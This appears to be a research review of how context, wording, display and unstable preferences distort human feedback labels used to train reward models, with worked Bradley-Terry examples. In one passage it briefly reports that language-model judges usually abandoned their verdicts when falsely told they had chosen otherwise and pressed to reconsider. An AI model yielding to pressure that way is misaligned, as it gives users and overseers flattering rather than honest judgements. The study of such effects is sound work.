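If her answers vary because she sometimes makes mistakes, she prefers A and this record is wrong. Asking her again helps, because the majority of three independent answers would favour A 84 percent of the time.

If her preference changes, her recorded choice was still right when she made it. Asking her again many times would show how often she wants each response, but it wouldn't reveal a single true preference. A model that always gave her A would disappoint her a quarter of the time. To do better, it would have to learn what changes her mind, such as whether she is in a hurry.

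If she mixes her choices on purpose, choosing B doesn't mean that she prefers B to A. She may even like A better, as was apparently true of the students who put their favourite voucher first and the other one second. She wanted some of each or, according to Dwenger and colleagues, to avoid being responsible for the decision. A form that allows only A or B can't record either wish.

If the comparison is hard, A is still probably better for her, and asking again would help confirm it. But a 75 percent share would be weak evidence of how much better A is, since a large difference that is hard to see can produce the same share as a small one that is easy to see.

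## How do the question, the display and the alternatives shift a choice?

The wording of the question, the order of the responses on the screen and the other options on offer can each make one response more likely to win, even when the responses themselves stay the same. These context effects push choices in a predictable direction, so they don't cancel out over many labels the way slips and passing moods largely do. If a form always shows the newer model's answer first, and people tend to favour whatever comes first, collecting more labels with that form won't remove the bias towards the newer model.

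### A bonus for coming first

Suppose response A is better than response B by Δ = 0.5, and whichever response comes first gets a bonus of 1. In the Bradley-Terry model, the bonus adds to A's lead when A comes first and subtracts from it when A comes second.

| Order | Difference behind the choice | How often people choose A |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.5 | 62% |
| A first | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 82% |
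| A second | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 38% |

If A always comes first, 100 labels give an estimate near 1.5, with a standard error of about 0.26. Collecting 10,000 labels cuts the standard error to about 0.03, but the estimate stays near 1.5. If A always comes second, B looks like the better response.

The remedy is counterbalancing, or showing the pair equally often in each order. The log-odds of choosing A are ln(0.82/0.18) ≈ 1.5 when A comes first and ln(0.38/0.62) ≈ −0.5 when it comes second. Their average, 0.5, is the true difference between the responses, and half the gap between the two log-odds, 1, is the bonus for coming first.

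Shuffling the order without recording it works less well. Pooled over both orders, people choose A about 60 percent of the time, which corresponds to a difference of only 0.4. The bonus no longer favours either response, but it acts as extra noise and makes the difference look smaller than it is.

### Order and display in real judgements

Reported order effects are small when people judge chatbot responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators preferred the second response in 41.6 percent of tasks and the first in 36.5 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later response may make a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have supplied the second response more often. The annotators' helpfulness scores show a similar gap. That fits a difference in quality, but annotators could see both responses when scoring, so order could have influenced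 the scores too. *Cheems* (2025), a project on reward models for Chinese, found no significant preference for either position among its human annotators.

Language models that act as judges can be much more sensitive to order. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), they kept their verdict in 64.8 percent of comparisons when the two responses were swapped. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) corrects an earlier version that reported 94.9 percent accuracy for an automated evaluator. The test had always put the preferred response first, and in 75.8 percent of pairs the evaluator picked whichever response came first. With the order shuffled, its accuracy would have been 57.1 percent.

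How an answer appears on the screen may influence people far more than its position. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. When a visitor's opening prompt repeated an earlier one, the site randomly either had the model write a new answer, which appeared gradually, or showed one of the model's stored answers all at once.

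Across 265 texts that were shown both ways, a text won an average of 57 percent of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29 percent when it appeared all at once. The difference in log-odds is about 1.2, slightly more than the invented order bonus above. The site's designers had expected faster answers to do better, if anything.

Voters explained their choices by content, calling the same text less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect when it appeared all at once, so their stated reasons would not have exposed the bias. Chen and colleagues suggest that text may seem to have taken more effort, or may be easier to follow, when people watch it unfold, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations. An annotation form that displays both responses the same way should avoid this bias.

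### Rating two responses or choosing between them

People who rate responses one at a time may favour different responses from people who choose between them. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared the two formats on 500 pairs of responses from a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated single responses from 1 to 7, and another thirteen chose the better response in a pair or marked the two as equal. The researchers combined three people's judgements of each item and took the higher-rated response in each pair as the preferred one. The two formats gave different results for 59.4 percent of the pairs.

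Most of these differences were between a tie in one format and a winner in the other, which happened in 45 percent of the pairs. The two formats gave opposite winners in 14.2 percent of the pairs, about a third of the pairs where both gave a winner.

Disagreement between people could also account for much of the 59.4 percent, because different people supplied the ratings and the choices. When Bansal and colleagues measured this disagreement for choices alone, one annotator agreed with the combined choice of three others 62.7 percent of the time, counting half an agreement when only one side reported a tie. Scoring the ratings against the choices in the same way gives about 63 percent, so the two formats agreed about as well as people who used the same format. Combined judgements contain less noise than one person's, so the two formats should agree somewhat more often than this if format made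 no difference. The format may therefore matter, but much less than the 59.4 percent suggests.

Ratings and choices agree much more closely when the same people give both. The annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* first scored each response and then chose between them, and the difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference, though doing both in one task probably encourages consistency. The choices also showed differences that the five-point scale missed, since annotators consistently favoured one response in 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal scores.

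There are reasons to expect format to have some real effect. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback on generated text, warns that people may overrate a text they see alone because they don't think of better alternatives. People may also weigh qualities differently when they choose than when they rate. In one example from Bansal and colleagues, the people who chose preferred a dense response to a dull one, while those who rated marked the dense response down heavily for its density and for not following the instructions.

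Whether people choose between answers or rate them can affect which system looks better. Bansal and colleagues made two improved versions of their model, one using feedback given as choices and the other using ratings. When people chose between each version's answers and those of a reference model, the choice-based version's win rate was 11.2 points higher than the original model's, and the rating-based version's was 5.3 points higher. When people rated the answers instead, the choice-based version gained 4.3 points and the rating-based version gained 5.

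### Length, confident style and fatigue

Length and tone are features of the responses, so strictly speaking they don't produce context effects. But like context effects, they push choices in a predictable direction, and it is often unclear whether an annotator wants a long answer or is just impressed by one.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 ratings from PRISM, whose participants had first said how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity. The survey never asked about length, formatting or refusals to answer, but these were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text-based measures of the qualities it did ask about. Part of the effect of length probably reflects real taste, because people who asked for shorter answers in their written comments also gave length less weight in their ratings.

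Annotators don't always prefer the longer response. Those working on *Cheems* tended to favour the longer response when the difference in length was moderate, but the shorter one when the difference was very large. In the data that Bansal and colleagues collected, where the model could write only short answers, the chosen and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words.

The evidence that people make mistakes is better for confident style. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answers were assertive. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

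Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality ratings, but Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may seem more assertive. An annotator who picks a confident answer because she missed its error probably still prefers correct answers. A reward model trained on many such choices would learn to score confidence instead of correctness.

Fatigue makes slips more likely, and it can also bias choices in one direction if tired annotators take shortcuts, such as always clicking the same side or choosing whichever answer looks longer. Direct measurements of fatigue in judgements of model outputs are hard to find, but some projects take precautions. *SIPO* (2025) had annotators each compare 200 pairs of generated images, with breaks as needed. It shuffled the order of the comparisons for each group and the sides on which the images appeared, and discarded the answers of anyone who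 picked the same side almost every time.

### The criterion in the question

Annotators asked "Which response is better?" must decide for themselves what "better" means. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) gives this ambiguity as a reason why annotators may agree with each other only about 65 percent of the time. The paper introduces a dataset of "reasonable preference reversals", in which changing the stated context changes which response is preferable. For instance, the simpler of two explanations may be better for a beginner and the more technical one for an expert. Both choices would be reasonable, but they would seem to contradict each other in a dataset that doesn't record the context.

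People asked to judge a response on one criterion may still be influenced by its other qualities. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included answers to the wrong prompt. Annotators correctly marked these answers as less relevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though they had been told to judge facts independently of the prompt. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of factual accuracy.

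### Teaching people to choose as the model assumes

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to use such effects deliberately to get people to choose as the model assumes, rather than changing the model to fit people's choices. Their participants compared short paths taken by a delivery van in a simple grid game. The van normally lost one point per move and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It gained one for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination. Everyone learned these values beforehand, so the researchers knew the true reward.

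They considered two main rules that people might follow:

- Partial return: prefer the path that collects more points.
- Regret: prefer the path that falls less far short of the best possible play from the starting point.

Suppose the van starts five moves from its destination. On path 1 it drives three moves away but picks up a coin, for a total of −2. On path 2 it drives three moves closer, for a total of −3. Partial return favours path 1. But with perfect play afterwards, the van would end with 40 points after path 1 and 45 after path 2, so regret favours path 2. Both models put the difference between the paths into the usual logistic formula.

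Each experiment randomly assigned people to a control group, a group steered towards partial return or a group steered towards regret.

- Numbers on screen: the steered groups saw each path's partial return or regret while choosing, without being told to use it. The groups had 39 to 43 people.
- Training: ten people per group. The steered groups learned to calculate one of the quantities and practised with feedback.
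- Training, then a new game: ten people per group had the same training but then chose between paths in a space game with different rewards.
- Question only: nine people per group. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The partial-return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule, in the control group and then in the group steered towards that rule.

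| Experiment | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Question only | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In every experiment, the control group followed regret more often than partial return, which left less room to steer people towards regret. Changing the question alone had a significant effect only for partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret training failed to carry over to the new game because it tired people, and the people who received it reported more difficulty concentrating.

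A further experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so that a good decision could have a bad outcome. One group again answered the question about decision-making, and another answered a new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", designed to make people judge the expected outcome. Neither question significantly increased agreement with its intended rule, but the new one significantly moved choices towards regret.

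The percentages make these results look more certain than they are. The trained groups also answered a different question (such as "which path has the highest score so far?") from the control group, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the question. The question experiment excluded 33 of its 60 participants for failing comprehension or attention checks. Its significance tests also treat several hundred choices per group as independent observations, although each group had only nine people.

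The researchers then trained reward functions on the choices and tested how well a van guided by each function would drive, as measured by the true points. When only the question changed, the van drove near-optimally more often for both rules, even though choices in the regret group matched regret no better than before. Displaying the numbers also helped for both rules, as did training people in one game before they chose in another.

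When people trained and chose in the same game, regret training improved the learned reward, but partial-return training made it worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing comparisons. If both paths have three moves, adding the same amount to the reward for every move raises both totals equally, so that amount can't be inferred from the choices. But the amount determines whether the van should finish quickly or keep driving to collect more reward. Adding 50 artificial comparisons in which one path reached the destination early improved the results.

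### Better measurement or steering?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people express their reward without changing the reward itself. This is plausible in the game, where everyone had learned the same points and the researchers could check the learned reward against those points. When people answer a clearer question and the learned reward improves, it is reasonable to call that better measurement.

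Partial-return training looks more like steering people's choices. When people rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, the average was 4.2 out of 7 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. The partial-return group apparently applied a rule that it only partly accepted. Answering a question about the highest score so far also requires a calculation, and someone can answer correctly while preferring the other path.

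Chatbot responses have no known points to check against. If training makes annotators' choices fit the assumed formula better, the formula may be capturing their views more accurately, or they may have learned to give the expected answers. We can't tell which from the fit alone, and the partial-return result shows that a better fit can come with a worse learned reward. Steering annotators is appropriate if they are supposed to apply a company's policy, but not if developers want to find out what people prefer.

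Developers could also ask more than one question and keep the answers separate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery. A question about outcomes would capture that winning is better than losing, while a question about decisions would capture that buying a ticket is still a poor decision. The distinction matters mostly for tasks with many steps. For single chatbot replies, partial return and regret lead to much the same training method.

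### When a third option changes the choice

Suppose an annotator is choosing between a brief answer and a thorough but longer one. Research on consumer choice describes three ways in which a third answer could change how the first two compare:

- Attraction effect: the third answer is as long as the thorough one but less thorough. The thorough answer now clearly beats something, and people choose it more often. This is also called the decoy effect.
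- Compromise effect: the third answer is even longer and more thorough. The thorough answer becomes the middle option, which makes it more appealing.
- Similarity effect: the third answer is almost the same as the thorough one. The two split their supporters, and the brief answer gains ground against each of them.

*Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (2018) illustrates these effects with products that differ in price and quality. All three effects violate Luce's axiom, under which adding a third option doesn't change the odds between the other two. If people choose the brief and thorough answers equally often, then under the axiom, adding a near-copy of the thorough one gives each of the three a third of the choices. If the copy instead takes choices only from the thorough answer, the brief answer keeps 50 percent and the other two get 25 percent each.

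Each of these three effects is a change in the odds between two options when a third is added. They can still occur in datasets of pairwise choices, because annotators may have seen more than two responses. PRISM participants saw up to four answers to the same prompt, and the comparisons from the 2014 translation workshop came from rankings of five. An annotator who sees only two responses at a time may also remember earlier ones from the same session, so a 400-word answer might seem like a reasonable compromise after a 1,000-word one. This is a conjecture, and a literature search found no human study of the three effects on model responses.

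Context-dependent choice models represent such effects by letting an option's value depend on the whole set S of available options. The probability of choosing option j is

P(j | S) = exp(u_j(S)) / Σ_k exp(u_k(S))

where the sum covers every option in the set. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, break the value into parts:

u_j(S) = v_j + Σ_k v_j(k) + Σ_(k,l) v_j(k, l) + …

Here v_j is option j's own value, v_j(k) is how much option k's presence changes that value, and v_j(k, l) is the additional change when k and l are both present. In the attraction effect, an option k that is inferior to j makes v_j(k) positive. In the similarity effect, an option k that is similar to j makes v_j(k) negative. In the compromise effect, extreme options k and l on either side of j make v_j(k, l) positive. DeepHalo is a neural network that adds these interactions layer by layer, so researchers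 can control how many options interact at once.

*Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) proposes two other designs. The first scores an option against each alternative separately and combines the results. The second averages the alternatives into a single summary and scores the option against that. In the paper's example of the first design, option a beats option b by 1.1 to 0.8 when the third option is c, but b beats a by 0.9 to 0.7 when the third option is d.

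A single pair of responses can't show which of these terms is at work. It reveals only one difference,

u_A − u_B = v_A + v_A(B) − v_B − v_B(A)

and many combinations of the four terms give the same result. To estimate them, researchers need to observe the same responses alongside different alternatives. The models also ignore the order of the options by design, so a bonus for coming first would need a term of its own.

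## Is there a stable preference behind the choice?

When we say that display order or wording biases a choice, we assume that the person already had a preference. But research on surveys and decision-making suggests that people sometimes answer questions on which they have no view, or form a view only while answering.

### Answers without a prior preference

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with the answers they gave months later. Ghafouri and colleagues summarise the answers as close to random from one interview to the next, which suggested that many people had no attitude to report. People give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and their answers change dramatically when a survey adds an "I don't know" option.

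In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described preference reversals, in which people prefer option A in a direct choice but give B the higher number when they value each one separately. The two answers should agree if they come from a single ranking. Slovic concluded in 1995 that people construct a preference when they need one, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than drawing on a complete ranking of options.

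A constructed preference still reflects something about the person, whereas a non-attitude doesn't. An annotator comparing two polite greetings may not care which is better. If she compares a blunt reply to a grieving person with a gentle one, she may care about both honesty and kindness but not decide which matters more until she has to choose.

Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference: it lasts, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does, and fits with related attitudes.

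### A tendency as a weak preference

As Ghafouri and colleagues grant, a tendency to choose A can be worth learning even if the person has no settled opinion. Suppose four considerations bear on a choice, three favouring A and one favouring B, and an annotator goes by whichever comes to mind first. If all four are equally likely to come to mind, she picks A 75 percent of the time. She constructs her answer each time, but her tendency to pick A is stable, so a model that gives her A will please her more often than one that gives her B.

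How often she picks A depends on the context. Suppose she picks A 95 percent of the time with one wording of the question and 55 percent with another. An equal mix of the two gives 75 percent. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the first wording gives a reward difference of 2.9, the second 0.2 and the mix 1.1. None of these is the true strength of her preference unless the developer first decides which contexts should count, such as those in which people will use the model.

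Non-attitudes do limited damage if people without a view pick at random. In the long run, such a person picks each response half the time, so the model's estimate of zero difference describes them fairly. When their choices are pooled with other people's, they make a preference look weaker. If 60 of 100 annotators pick A with 90 percent probability and the other 40 pick at random, A still wins 74 percent of the time, but the estimated difference falls from 2.2 to 1.0. If those 40 people all pick the longer response instead, they bias the estimate toward longer responses, and the model treats their habit as a preference.

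### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues propose sorting annotations into four categories before training on them.

| Category | What lies behind the answer | Typical sign | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a wish to complete the task | Large swings on content that gives no reason for them | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot | Different answers to equivalent wordings | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
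| Measurement artifact | A fault in the task or in how the person did it | Illogical answers, such as a high score for a failed reply | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person's values or tastes, which may not be fully settled | Stable answers across time and wording | Train on it and allow for differences between people |

They suggest four tests of consistency: asking the same question later, rewording it, changing the order of the responses, and comparing answers to different questions that involve the same value. In the first three, an annotator's score is the share of questions she answers the same way both times. A low score on the first test suggests non-attitudes, on the second constructed preferences, and on the third careless answering.

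In practice, these tests may not separate a weak preference from none. The formal version assumes that people with a preference almost always repeat their answer, and treats agreement near 50 percent as a likely sign of non-attitudes. Someone with the 75 percent tendency would repeat their answer 62.5 percent of the time, which fits neither case well. The cheapest version of the test repeats at least 15 to 20 items per annotator. With 20 items, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, too large to reliably distinguish 62.5 percent from 50.

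Consistency tests also can't detect when people understand a question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, yet both can answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other methods for this problem, such as interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria.

### Similar questions, different scores

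Ghafouri and colleagues analysed two datasets to find out how common inconsistency is. They did not treat either as pairwise choices. The first, PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024), contains ratings of chatbot replies. Participants moved a slider on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the site recorded its position as a score from 1 to 100 without showing them the number. The second comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 without seeing any responses.

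Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings, then compared the scores the same person gave for each. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent).

Both counts include differences that people had good reason to make. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompts were identical but the replies differed, and participants were supposed to score better replies higher.

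An appendix to the same paper gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 54.9 percent of 43,933 pairs, with the same similarity threshold. Most of these pairs are probably different replies to a single prompt. Participants rated up to four replies to their opening prompt and two in each later turn, enough for up to 67,000 such pairs across the dataset. If most of the pairs are of this kind, the 54.9 percent mainly shows that people often thought one reply was much better than another.

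The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. Its 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these pairs Ghafouri and colleagues expected one prompt to get a higher harm score. In one pair, for example, one prompt asks how a school records grades and the other asks what personal details it keeps about pupils. In 106 comparisons, the person scored the prompt expected to score higher more than 15 points above the other. These make up 44 percent of the 240 comparisons counted as inconsistent in the 35.7 percent figure, although a later analysis in the same paper counts them as consistent.

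The three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent are a fairer test. Scores differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of these comparisons and by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

Even these differences don't show that people lacked a view. The average score for the reactor requests was 79.6 with one wording and 64.7 with the other, so the wording seems to have moved many people in the same direction, as a context effect would. The prompts within a pair may also not be fully equivalent. One prompt asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while its partner asks for detailed steps without that condition.

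### Identical replies, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues then looked for cases in PRISM where the same person had given different scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. They found 44, with gaps of 15 to 90 points, and assigned each to one of their four categories.

| Category | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
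| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

They reasoned that no preference about a routine greeting could explain scores from 10 to 100. The Kanye West reply could seem balanced or evasive, so the person may have judged it by a different standard each time.

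The 57 percent is a share of cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected for being inconsistent, so it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are. Kirk and colleagues found a separate set of 44 cases in which a participant received identical replies to a prompt, usually from two versions of the same model. The participants' scores for the identical replies differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8. When different people scored the same reply, the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 35.4 points. But participants nearly always rated the identical replies together, so the small differences don't show whether they would have given the same scores weeks later.

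The repeated ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues found may not test stability over time either. The researchers describe the scores as coming from different occasions, but after the opening turn, PRISM participants rated two replies from the same model side by side. Several examples come from the middle of a conversation, such as a reply to someone giving thanks for investment advice, and the same exchange is unlikely to have happened word for word on another day. In such cases people probably gave different scores to two identical replies on the same screen, which suggests inattention more than a change of mind. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, which is also consistent with a slider left at its midpoint.

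The categories also depend on the researchers' judgement, since one feature they coded was whether they could think of a plausible preference about the content. They classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. Their typical profile of a non-attitude already included generic content, so this result is largely built into the taxonomy, although they cite it as evidence that the taxonomy captures real distinctions. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

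### Does removing inconsistent annotators change the result?

The most striking claim in the paper is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority judgement of harm for 18.6 percent of PluriHarms prompts. This analysis doesn't use repeated answers. For each annotator, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of scores within a harm theme / expected variance in random sets of that person's scores

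A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores within a theme, such as privacy or child harm, are no more alike than scores picked at random. But prompts within a theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so someone who scores a question about school record-keeping at 10 and a request for one child's address at 90 would look less consistent than someone who scores both at 90.

The researchers split annotators at the median ratio into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, then simulated panels of five. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the majority changed on 17 of the 150 prompts when panels came only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The reported 18.6 percent seems to add these together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7 percent. Removing the less consistent half would change the majority on only 11.3 percent of prompts.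 Any smaller group might produce some of those changes, because Li and colleagues deliberately drew 64 percent of the prompts from the middle of the harm scale, where majorities are often narrow.

The more consistent half also gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average than the other half's. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this gap as the shift caused by filtering, but dropping one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

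The researchers conclude from this gap that inconsistency goes with more permissive judgements, so it isn't neutral noise. The scale may partly explain this, because someone who scores most prompts in a dangerous theme near 100 has little room to vary and will tend to look both strict and consistent. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

### Objections and replies

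One objection is that better noise models could handle all of this, for example by adding terms for each annotator and each item. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the categories need different treatment because a non-attitude contains no information about values, while a constructed preference contains some if the wording stays fixed. That is a good reason to distinguish them, but developers can act on it only if they can tell the categories apart, and the 44 cases don't show that they can. Noise models can also treat some causes separately, such as the advantage a response gets from being shown first.

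A second objection is that inconsistencies average out over large datasets. The reply is that systematic ones, like order effects, don't.

Inattention is a simpler explanation for much of the evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistencies vary with content and wording, and persist among people who pass attention checks. This makes inattention unlikely to explain everything, but attention may also vary with content. People can pass a check and still rush through a greeting because they have less reason to read it carefully.

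Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that testing for consistency with a small set of repeated items would add 5 to 10 percent to the cost of annotation. They also argue that human feedback will still be needed as models train more on tasks with checkable answers, because people have to judge what is acceptable or safe. They accept that nobody yet knows how common non-attitudes are in training data.

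### When people defend a choice they didn't make

In choice blindness experiments, participants choose between two options, and the experimenter secretly swaps the chosen one for the other before asking them to explain their decision. In the original study, which used photographs of faces, participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted this method to annotation. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses and explained half of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and left out the other response. Participants did not report 182 of the 200 swaps (91 percent), and 39 of the 50 reported none.

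One participant had chosen an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page instead showed an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate.

Explanations like this were less common than the 91 percent suggests. Language models classified what each explanation referred to, and people checked the results.

| What the explanation referred to | Share of the 200 swaps |
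|---|---|
| The swap itself, which the participant reported | 9.0% |
| The response originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The response shown after the swap | 21.0% |
| Neither, only general praise | 35.5% |

The experiment therefore shows that people can defend a choice they didn't make. In about a fifth of the cases, they gave specific reasons for it. In a larger share, they described the response they had chosen even though the page showed the other one, so some trace of the first choice had survived. Nine people who reported no swaps at the time described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. An annotator's written explanation is weak evidence of why she chose a response.

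The experiment doesn't show that the first choice was unstable, because Wu never asked participants to make the same comparison again and leaves that to future research. Someone might prefer A to B every time, yet forget the exact text of A and find something good to say about B when asked. In ordinary annotation, nobody swaps the responses after the click, so 91 percent isn't an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

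Other choice blindness studies come closer to showing that people construct preferences. In some experiments that Wu cites, people's later choices between faces followed the choice that the experimenter had falsely attributed to them. In others, false feedback about people's political answers changed how they intended to vote. The original preferences can't have been very firm if false feedback could change later choices.

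Wu also falsely told fifteen language models acting as judges that they had picked the other response. Nine almost never accepted this, but when openly pressed to reconsider, the typical model gave way about 91 percent of the time. In further experiments, Wu deliberately corrupted training labels to measure the effect on reward models.

### Is there a consistent preference underneath?

Economists face the same problem when they judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug. The median value was $3.12 among students who chose between the mug and various sums of money, and $7.12 among those who were given the mug and could then sell it. The difference seems irrational, but the experiment doesn't show which value is right.

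Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They object that these economists imagine a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell without explaining how that agent would form consistent preferences.

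In one thought experiment, an ordinary man named Joe is more likely to take cream cake in a cafeteria when it is displayed prominently. The question is whether the display would still affect someone with Joe's tastes but with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. Better reasoning would help this person work out the consequences of eating the cake, but it might not settle how much he wants it, and the display could still influence that.

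Infante and colleagues accept purification where there is an objective standard. If two companies sell the same energy, we can reasonably assume that customers want to pay less, even if a complicated tariff leads them to pay more. Some choices between chatbot responses have such a standard, and others don't. An annotator who chose an answer with a factual error would probably change her mind if she noticed it, so it makes sense to say that she really preferred the correct answer. But more information may not settle whether she prefers a warm tone or a brisk one.

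One defence of purification, which Infante and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, is that a preference is closer to a judgement than to a feeling. On this view, preferring A means ranking it higher after considering everything you think matters, and the position of a cake shouldn't matter. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, bases another defence on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. Beck argues that purification can use this standard without assuming there is a rational agent inside the person. But there may be several ways to make someone's attitudes consistent, and the standard alone may not determine which to choose.

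Another approach avoids the question of inner preferences. In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel propose that, roughly, option x counts as better than option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Bernheim describes this as defining welfare in terms of choice instead of well-being or underlying objectives. If a person's choices conflict across contexts, the method may leave the two options unranked.

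Applied to annotation, this rule would rank far fewer pairs of responses than the Bradley-Terry model. In the earlier example of a bonus for coming first, the Bradley-Terry model still ranked response A above response B after correcting for order. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would give no ranking, because people sometimes chose B in both orders. Since annotators reverse many of their choices, a strict version of the rule would leave a large part of a typical dataset unranked.

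Bernheim and Rangel allow choices to be discarded when something impaired a person's ability to pay attention or process information. The remaining choices may then be consistent. Infante and colleagues consider this similar to purification, but it requires a smaller assumption. A developer who removes answers from people who failed an attention check has to claim that those answers are unreliable, but doesn't have to claim to know what those people would have chosen had they paid attention.

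Some critics reject preferences as the target of alignment altogether. Wu cites *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, for the argument that a preference-based approach is inadequate. Unstable choices only partly support that conclusion, because developers may just need better ways to measure preferences. But even stable preferences wouldn't be a sufficient target. Kirk and colleagues point out that what people prefer can be bad for them, for example when they want a chatbot to seem human despite evidence that this can cause harm.

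## What can be inferred from one choice, and under which assumptions?

Suppose an annotator picks response A over response B, and there are only two possibilities: she values A more by 1 point (Δ = +1) or B more by 1 point (Δ = −1). Before she chooses, both are equally likely. Under the Bradley-Terry model she picks A with probability σ(1) = 0.73 if Δ = +1 and 0.27 if Δ = −1, so by Bayes' rule

P(Δ = +1 | she picks A) = (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

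Each further independent choice of A multiplies the odds by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and each choice of B cancels one choice of A. The probability is 0.88 after two choices of A and 0.95 after three.

One choice contains almost no information about the size of the gap, Δ. Suppose Δ could be +1, 0 or −1, each with a starting probability of one third. After she chooses A once, the probability of +1 rises to 0.49 and the probability of −1 falls to 0.18, but the probability of 0, meaning that she has no preference, is still one third.

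Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, measured the information in a single choice using data from an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single judgement carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer (a fair coin flip carries 1 bit) and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was.

### Pooling choices from different pairs

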